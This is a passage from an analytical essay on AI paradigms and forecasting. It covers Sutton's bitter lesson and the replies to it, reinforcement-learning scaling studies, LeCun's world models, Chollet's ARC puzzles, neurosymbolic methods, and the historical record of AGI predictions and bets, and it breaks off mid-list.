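These laws describe learning to predict text, so they may not apply to the later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. In early examples this stage used little computing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much for it as for learning from text, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In that study, the early part of a training run predicted the final result well. But the performance of different methods levelled off at different limits, and some that did better with little computing did worse with a lot. A laboratory could therefore put a lot of computing into a method with a low limit.

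*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a predictable power law for mathematical problems. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank with each increase in size and approached a limit. Outside LLMs, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws to programs learning Craftax, a survival game, and found that no single power law held throughout training. The paper casts doubt on whether scaling laws exist for reinforcement learning in general.

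Computing power clearly helps systems learn from experience as well as from text, but the evidence that it helps predictably is much weaker for experience. This is a problem for people who expect learning from experience to take over once human text runs short.

### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to head MIT's AI laboratory, answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people still supplied human knowledge, but in different ways. They designed convolution and chose the shape of each network and how to train it. They also collected and labelled millions of pictures, which he saw as another way of building in knowledge. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without people.

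He also thought that some gaps in a network's knowledge were harmful. One network trained for driving classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red.

The evidence on network design now favours Sutton more than it did in 2019. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Google researchers replaced convolution with a transformer that had almost no built-in knowledge of images. The transformer did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. Built-in knowledge made up for a shortage of data, as Sutton would have expected.

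Brooks's point about training data has held up better. LLMs still depend on a lot of human knowledge. Their developers pay people to write good answers and compare others, and people decide which problems the models practise on. This work is easier to expand than MYCIN's rules were, because someone can recognise a good answer without being able to state the rules for producing one.

Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, that computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts while a brain needs 20, and that chips were improving more slowly. He was right that costs would rise, but this has not stopped progress so far. Rising costs do change Sutton's argument, which depended on each unit of computing getting cheaper. Much of the recent growth in computing has come from spending more, and budgets can't keep multiplying for as long as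 the price of computing has been falling.

### Sutton on LLMs

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger LLMs, but Sutton does not. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs use massive computing but are also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of his lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he called them both a positive and a negative example. He thinks they scaled superbly while there was more internet text to learn from, but that the limits of that text will eventually hold them back.

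Sutton objects that LLMs learn what a person would say in a situation, which he thinks is different from learning what will happen if they act. They also have no goal in the world, so they get no feedback on whether what they said was right. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, which Sutton thinks is a serious fault because the world is far more complicated than any program, and no training beforehand can cover everything a particular job requires. A new employee, for example, learns what a client likes and how the company works, and nobody could have put all of that into a training set.

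Patel argued that predicting the next token and adjusting to the error is already a kind of learning from experience. He also pointed out that LLMs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and so seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a program can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is different because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, whereas a program has to learn how the physical world works.

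Patel's objection has become stronger. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that LLMs can now solve research-level mathematics problems. Human text has therefore not limited what they can do in a subject where a computer can check the answer. Sutton's complaint that models get no feedback on what is right applies to the first stage of training but not to practice on problems with checkable answers. His other complaint, that models stop learning once they are in use, still applies to most of them.

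Laboratories also use synthetic data, examples that a program generates, to get past the limits of human text. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by hand, and that the program should do this itself.

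In July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced a company, Oak Lab, to build such programs. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". His alternative has had great success in games, but nothing built on it can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as an LLM. Sutton calls LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough, and estimates that skilled use of language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

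### From "learning won" to general intelligence

Learning's success over hand-coding does not show that any current learning method can reach general intelligence. Spam filters that count words beat hand-written patterns, but no amount of extra mail would make them generally intelligent. The history shows which methods worked better, but it gives little evidence of how far the better ones can go.

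The winning methods have not stayed dominant either. Deep Blue's kind of search was not enough to produce a champion Go program, which also needed learning. In speech and translation, neural networks later replaced the statistical methods that had displaced hand-written rules. This record is good evidence that the best future systems will learn and use a lot of computing, but much weaker evidence that they will be larger versions of today's LLMs. Sutton told Patel that his lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not apply to the next 70 years.

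A forecast of AGI based on this history also has to assume that today's training methods will keep improving performance on nearly all intellectual work as computing power grows, and will reach human level before data or money runs out. The heads of the leading laboratories defend versions of this assumption. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was one of Kaplan's co-authors in 2020, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable mental skill as they are given more computing power and training tasks. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

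Amodei's claim goes well beyond the scaling laws, which predict only the loss. Nguyen points out that existing theory often can't predict when a network will handle unfamiliar cases or remain reliable. Amodei's claim rests instead on the record of AI systems on many kinds of tests, which is better evidence of ability than a falling loss. But that record covers only skills that have good tests. Nguyen suggests that one reason models are still poor at learning over long periods may be that nobody has a strong test for it. Sutton thinks this ability matters most.

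Altman's formula implies that progress gets increasingly expensive. If each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, and one step costs $1 billion, the next three cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Cheaper chips and better training methods bring these prices down, and they would have to keep doing so for progress to stay affordable. Even if the formula is exactly right, it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because it doesn't include the number of steps remaining.

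Patel defends a weaker premise, that LLMs are the right place to start and that learning from experience can be added to them. He compares this with how people learn to hunt and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic. Nobody could work it out alone, so the young copy their elders first and improve on the method later. Sutton replies that imitation is a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He adds that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to those who didn't.

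Javed's position is closer to Patel's. He doesn't object to training a model on text before it starts to learn on the job. But he doubts that anyone could simply add continual learning to an existing LLM, because his algorithms must also learn how to learn, starting at the beginning of training, so he would use them to train a new large model from scratch. Neither approach has yet produced a general system that keeps learning reliably from a single stream of its own experience, and Sutton describes what he and Javed have so far as "a vision and inklings".

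## The view that another shift is still to come

Sutton expects a different kind of learning system to overtake LLMs. Many other researchers also think general intelligence needs a new method, though they disagree about which one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls them "paradigm shift advocates" and contrasts them with "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of today's systems to reach general intelligence as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. The advocates' forecasts range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Some advocates argue from history, since the field has changed its methods every few decades. Others argue that today's systems lack something that general intelligence requires.

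### Church's pendulum

Church wanted students to keep learning Chomsky's objections. He also described the history of language research as a swing between empiricists, who learn from data, and rationalists, who start from logic and rules.

- 1950s: empiricism, with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory
- 1970s: rationalism, with Chomsky and Minsky
- 1990s: empiricism, with the researchers at IBM and AT&T
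- 2010s: "A Return to Rationalism?"

Church expected younger researchers to rebel against his generation, as his had rebelled against Chomsky's. He admitted that he drew the swinging curve to make a point and had not fitted it to data.

The rebellion came, but it revived neural networks instead, as Church and Liberman acknowledged in 2021. They relabelled the 2010s as a third period of empiricism, and they now think the pendulum was an unfortunate metaphor.

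The forecast failed partly because it was based on three periods and allowed for only two camps, so any move away from statistics had to be a return to rules. Church was right that the methods of his day had serious limits but wrong about what would replace them, since networks with many layers overcame those limits by learning.

Church and Liberman still think it is a good bet that "the future will not be like the present". They expect some mixture of logic, probability and neural networks, but don't try to predict the proportions.

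Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the next shift will take. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t. The usual formula for the chance of lasting at least s more years is t/(t + s). Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important advance. The chance that none comes within three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one does. For an advance as big as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five years.

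The post reasonably concludes that people who think LLMs can't reach general intelligence should not assume that it is far away. But its numbers depend on the choice of landmarks, as Church's did. The post also lists the step-by-step reasoning that LLMs gained in 2024, and counting from there would cut the median wait to two years. An advance as important as the transformer might still fall short of general intelligence, so the wait could include several shifts.

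The post predicts that AI systems will speed up the search for new methods. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view that today's systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own replacements.

### LeCun and world models

LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

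He wants to build world models, which predict the state of the world after an action. A robot with a good world model could plan how to pick up a cup by predicting the results of several possible movements and choosing the one that ends with the cup in its hand.

LeCun argues that the way LLMs learn does not carry over to the physical world. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is fixed. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of what changes between frames, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable. In a talk covered by French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said that video generators handle this by inventing plausible details.

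His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). In outline, training works like this:

1. One network turns part of a video into a list of numbers.
2. A second network turns a later part into another list.
3. A third network predicts the second list from the first. For a robot, it also receives the action the robot took.
4. Training adjusts the networks to make the prediction closer to the real second list.

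The networks don't have to predict the leaves, because they can omit them from the lists. But they could also give every video the same list, and their predictions would then always be correct but useless. Training therefore needs an extra constraint to keep the lists informative.

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system from Meta, as an example. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories, picking up and moving objects without further training there. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is narrow. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's aim but found that current models were still brittle.

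LeCun also says that the public text on the internet, about 10^14 bytes, is about as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. Assuming 11 waking hours a day, the child receives about 1.7 million bytes a second. The comparison shows that there is plenty of data besides text. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one second of video looks much like the next, while people have already condensed what they know into text.

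His other main evidence is that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), he made this point in Seoul in October 2026 and also said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable.

This concession limits LeCun's argument. If general intelligence means doing most intellectual work, a system might reach it without being able to drive a car or load a dishwasher. His argument is stronger against the claim that LLMs will soon do everything people can, including physical work.

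### Chollet and learning new tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, explain that efficiency matters because a program with no intelligence could solve any task by trying everything if it had unlimited resources.

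Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this. Each one shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, for example, loose squares might fall to the bottom. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary training. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness.

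ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying every possibility. Its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. Most people can solve most of them, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

Chollet's proposed remedy combines learning with program search. The system searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, using a neural network to choose which programs to try first.

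LLMs trained only to predict text did badly on the first version of the ARC-AGI test. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did very well. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, wrote in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that this marked the end of attempts to reach AGI by scaling text prediction alone. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

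Chollet was therefore right that bigger text predictors were not enough, but developers supplied what was missing within a few years by training LLMs further. Some people will see his newer, harder test, ARC-AGI-3, as moving the goalposts. Case and Danger reply that the ARC tests were never meant to detect AGI. They test for a minimum level of ability to handle new problems, so passing one proves less than its name suggests.

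### Marcus and rules with variables

Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* illustrates why with a simple network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. The output for the last digit has its own weights, and its correct answer in training is always 0, so it learns to give 0. Shown 1111, the network returns 1110. A person learns the rule "copy x, whatever x is", which can also be written as a one-line program.

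Today's LLMs copy numbers without trouble. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying a digit in one position applies to the others. Marcus's example therefore shows a fault in one network design, which a change to the network fixed. He claims more broadly that a network's approximation of a rule can fail on unfamiliar cases, whereas the rule itself can't. Sarma and colleagues mention such failures in LLMs and say researchers still disagree about whether further scaling will remove them.

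LeCun and Marcus are both prominent critics of LLMs, but they expect different shifts. LeCun would keep deep learning and change what the network predicts, while Marcus wants to add something that isn't deep learning.

### What researchers told AAAI

The best-known evidence that researchers expect another shift is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the society whose conference titles Senator counted. Its president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and the society also received 475 responses to a survey of its wider community. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

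In one survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with forecasts by Altman and Amodei. The question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs. According to The Decoder, the panel thought current systems were weak at long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and had no structured memory of past events.

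Respondents also estimated how much of a system would need to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. This is weaker evidence than it looks because only about 55% of respondents, roughly 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said the subject was relevant to their own research. It is also unclear what it would mean for a system to be 50% symbolic.

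The survey is good evidence that most researchers in this community were sceptical in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen, and respondents had not seen the advances of the following eighteen months. Their answers might also depend on whether they counted reasoning training as a new approach or as part of a current one.

No later survey seems to have repeated the scaling question. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found that about 71% of researchers did not consider current LLM systems intelligent. The number who called LLMs intelligent fell between the numbers for ants and amoebas. But people can deny that a system is intelligent and still expect it to do most intellectual work.

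### Symbols inside learning systems

Symbolic methods have already returned, mostly as tools that LLMs use. The most common example is code. If a user asks for the average of 10,000 sales figures, the model can write a short program for the computer to run. The model chooses the method, but the program runs according to exact rules that people designed, so the arithmetic is reliable. The model may still have written a program that answers the wrong question.

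*From Tool Calling to Symbolic Thinking* (de la Torre, 2025) proposes a design that would bring back Lisp itself. The LLM marks part of its output as Lisp code. Another program pauses the LLM, runs the code, inserts the result into the text and lets the LLM continue. The Lisp session stays open, so the LLM can reuse and rewrite functions it defined earlier. De la Torre chose Lisp because its programs and data have the same form, a feature that MYCIN's builders had also used. He had not built or tested the system.

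Mathematics has the strictest division of labour. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs, and a small program, the kernel, checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. It either accepts a proof or rejects it. The work goes like this:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean.
2. The model proposes a proof, or the next step of one.
3. Lean checks it and reports any errors.
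4. The model tries again.

The result of the check can also serve as the reward during training. Avigad describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof used reinforcement learning on top of Lean to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). By his account, he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct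 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the outside mathematician Michael Rubinstein, describes further computer checks that confirmed the result and a later version of the proof with 76,000 lines.

Reading the original 17 million lines at one line a second would take a person more than six months without a break. Nobody has to, because the kernel checks every line. People only have to check that the theorem and its definitions, as written in Lean, express the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can't check this. As Sun points out, logic can be correct about a model of the world that is wrong.

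### AlexNot

Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out how much a program could do on ARC puzzles without a neural network. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples, because a program that reproduces the grids in less space than a list of every square has probably captured the rule. It changes candidate programs at random and keeps the better ones, guided by hand-written pattern detectors for basic ideas like those the puzzles use. It keeps a range of possible answers, and a person can read each program.

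AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in ARC-AGI-2's public set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. The second- and third-place teams in the 2025 contest scored 16.53% and 12.64%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The comparison is rough because those teams were scored on a private set of puzzles that entrants could not study.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest. According to NVIDIA, the NVARC team used large models in advance to generate practice puzzles and trained smaller networks on them. During the test, those networks trained further on each puzzle's own examples. The combination scored 31.53%. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private set, but IntuitionLabs lists it at 27.64%, so the gain would be either 7.5 points or about 4, which is between five and nine more puzzles on a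 set of 120.

The symbolic program evidently solved some puzzles that the neural one missed, and it used very little computing. But the two combined still perform far below the best LLMs, which use far more computing. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Claude also helped them write AlexNot's code.

### Who was right?

In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argues that the use of code by LLMs supports his position. He says networks become more reliable when they hand exact work to a symbolic program, which is roughly what he and Lenat proposed in 2023. The AAAI panel adds that symbolic reasoning never went away. Programs that guarantee their conclusions check computer chip designs and the safety of communication protocols.

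A supporter of learning can reply that the symbolic part has the easier job. The kernel can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but could never have found one. Finding one took a learned system, Claude, working with Alpöge, and AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs also came from a learned system. Sutton objected to built-in human knowledge, and a model that writes its own programs has little of it. This reply is mostly right, but it leaves out Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that volunteers wrote in Lean. Mathlib is a large hand-built knowledge base that works, unlike Cyc's attempt at common sense, probably because mathematical definitions are exact.

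Sun thinks neither side has won, because symbols are moving from inside the machine to the boundary between machines and people: "Symbols are not intelligence. Symbols are interfaces." Church and Liberman similarly think a combination of methods has always done better than any pure method.

Combinations of learned and symbolic methods support symbolic AI's claim that exact rules are valuable for reasoning. They also count against its claim that people must write down most of a system's knowledge. They work best where a program can check the answer, as Lean does for mathematical proofs. No such program can check whether a business plan is sensible or a parent is smiling, and on such questions LLMs still rely mainly on what they have learned.

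## How often predictions about general intelligence have been right

People who expect a new paradigm and people who expect scaling to be enough disagree by decades about when general intelligence will arrive. One way to judge their forecasts is to look at how earlier ones turned out. To date, no predicted date for human-level AI has been right. The people who doubted those predictions have been right about them so far, but since 2022 several of them have lost bets about particular tasks.

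### Dates that have passed

The rows below on Simon, Good and Minsky rely on Muehlhauser's (2016) review for the funder Open Philanthropy, which traced many early forecasts to their original sources. The perceptron row comes from an article that Rosenblatt (1958) wrote for his laboratory's magazine. Hinton's remark is in Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017), Elon Musk's is in Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and Amodei's is in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026).

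| Who and when | Approach | Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Symbolic | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | Neural network | A machine will identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" | Very soon | The Perceptron sorted simple pictures after training |
| Simon, 1960 | Symbolic | Machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1980 | Missed |
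| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1962 | None in particular | Machines will take over the hardest problems in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Mostly symbolic | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so about 1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | None in particular | A machine will far surpass the cleverest person | About 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
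| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | Mostly symbolic | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
| Hinton, 2014 | Neural network | A program will watch a YouTube video and tell the story | 2019 | Came several years late |
| Musk, 2024 | LLM | AI will be "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, 2025 | LLM | AI will write 90% of code | Three to six months | Later public estimates at large companies were about 25–30% |

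Early approaches other than symbolic AI also attracted bold claims. Rosenblatt introduced the Perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". That July, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The machine did learn, but only from sample pictures that people had labeled with the right answers.

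Simon's 1960 forecast is milder in context than in quotation. He was writing about what machines would be technically able to do, and he expected people to keep many jobs anyway, including work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant a machine with fully human abilities. But in the passage about replacing people in organisations, which Church also quotes, Simon went on to predict a tested theory of human thought and its interaction with emotion within the same period, and he was wrong about that too.

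The 1970 Minsky quotation is the most famous in the table and the least reliable. It comes from Brad Darrach's Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying this is from 1981, so it does not settle what he thought in 1970, but his undisputed 1967 statement was optimistic.

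The recent misses are harder to score. Keenable lists 29 people whose deadlines for AI had passed by August 2026, 12 of whom made their forecasts after 2015. Because the list contains only misses, it can't give a success rate. It also counts forecasts that came true late as misses, which fits their wording but hides how close some came. Amodei's date was too early, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was right about the direction. Promises about self-driving cars did worse. The heads of Renault-Nissan and Ford, and a founder of the ride-hailing firm Lyft, all missed the dates they had set between 2020 and 2025.

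Lenat's forecasts for Cyc and Japan's forecasts for its Fifth Generation project also failed. Several others are still open, including Altman's and one by Musk, who said in 2022 that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long given the same year for a computer that can pass as human in conversation. Luu graded Kurzweil's past forecasts in *Futurist predictions* and found 7% of them accurate.

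### What studies of the forecasts found

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study. Researchers had found 257 predictions about AI in the literature since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Experts had made 62 of these predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs the other 33.

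The data partly supported the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the experts, 21 of 62 (34%) expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 had predicted dates about as far ahead as the rest. The data did not support another common theory, that forecasters pick a date near the end of their own lives in the hope that AI will save them. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

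Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible skill at predicting artificial general intelligence. Research on expert judgement suggests that this is because they lacked feedback. People become good at forecasting when they make similar judgements often and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about a machine that has never existed.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes hard work from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers can estimate the first reasonably well, but it is very hard to predict when a new idea will come. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and remarked that its age suggested a solution wasn't close. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later. Many forecasts assume that AI will arrive when computers become powerful enough, without showing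 that no new idea is needed. Today's forecasts from scaling laws don't show this either.

The study is limited because it covers only fifteen failures and one person's judgement determined every date. Muehlhauser raises the more serious problem that these collections come from a narrow group of people. Of the 65 individual forecasts in a related set, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. Most early AI papers did not predict a date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

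In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. The first two groups, nearly three fifths of the sample, were wrong, since no such computer existed by 2022. The remaining two fifths could still be right. Many researchers were more cautious than Simon and Minsky, even near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of the hype.

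He dates that peak to 1956–1973. He thinks the expert-system boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow products and much less about human-level machines. If he is right, that boom is a poor example of an earlier failed claim of general intelligence.

Old forecasts are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most were too vague to judge or gave no degree of confidence. They also usually lacked a simple baseline for comparison. Minsky's "within a generation" is too vague to judge and gives no degree of confidence.

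### The doubters' record

The most famous early critic of AI was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but was impressed by it, and he thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented the report. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for "a digital computer" when he meant one running the symbolic programs of the day, and taken literally, those statements were too strong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his critique among its five detailed case studies.

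Claude Shannon made a similar criticism without ruling anything out. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components shared each function and no single part had a job that anyone could describe. This describes a neural network fairly well. Two years later he said he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, and he was right about that too.

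Later doubts about deep learning have proved less accurate. In September 2014 an online audience asked Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, about language. He said that deep learning's results were weaker there than in vision, and that he was "much less convinced" that the way forward was to combine huge amounts of data with networks nobody could interpret. Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, discussed both reservations in the article that Nautilus reprinted. Manning agreed with the first and thought it could easily stay true, because the dramatic gains might be possible only for sound and images. He was much less persuaded by the second.

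Jordan's first point was correct when he made it, but LLMs have since overturned both of his points. The combination he doubted is a good description of how developers build them. He never said that machines would fail at language, and when asked how he would spend a billion dollars on research, he chose a NASA-sized programme on language. He was wrong about the method, as Rich was when she dismissed neural networks in 1983. Brooks made a similar mistake when he predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. Brooks is the only person on Keenable's list whose forecast was too pessimistic.

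Church's forecast of a return to rationalism also failed, although he was sceptical of the methods he had helped to establish.

### Marcus's bets

Marcus has offered to bet on his doubts, so other people can check them. When Musk gave 2029 as the likely date for AGI, Marcus offered to bet against it. His open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, pointed to Musk's record of missed dates. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, then announced the larger stake. After Musk forecast AGI by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet again, and an investor proposed raising that stake to $10 million. Marcus was right about 2025, and the 2029 date has not yet passed.

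These were challenges to someone who had not accepted them. The bet that Marcus and Brundage agreed on 30 December 2024 has two sides and a panel of judges. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They include:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh;
- learning almost any new video game within hours;
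- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
- writing a Pulitzer-calibre book with little or no human help;
- making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help;
- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what the most capable people can do, so Brundage needs AI to do at least two of them even if it does the other six.

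If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At face value, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Both men promised to donate their amounts either way, so the outcome determines only who picks the charities. Even so, Brundage meant the odds to express strong confidence, and a result just short of eight would be a clear miss for him.

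Marcus's broader statements are harder to score than his bets. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) argued that LLMs "still don't truly understand multiplication" however much data they get. Its example was a model with 2 billion parameters that still made many mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic records. Three years later, a much more capable LLM helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't strictly refute him, because nobody has agreed on a test for true understanding, and current models also rely on further training and tools such as Lean. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus says that his main claim in 2022 was about what pure scaling of training data could do. He has a good case for that narrower claim, given the results on Chollet's first puzzles.

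### Forecasts about particular tasks

Questions about particular tasks can be settled within a few years, so they test forecasters better than questions about AGI do. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 such questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 that had resolved by June 2023. By comparison, Armstrong and Sotala had found only 15 expired forecasts of human-level AI from six decades.

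In a 2016 survey, AI experts predicted when machines would reach various milestones. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* checked their predictions against what had happened and compared them with the same dates shuffled at random among the milestones. The results slightly supported the idea that experts know which areas will move fastest. Progress was faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

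Several people who bet against fast progress have since conceded:

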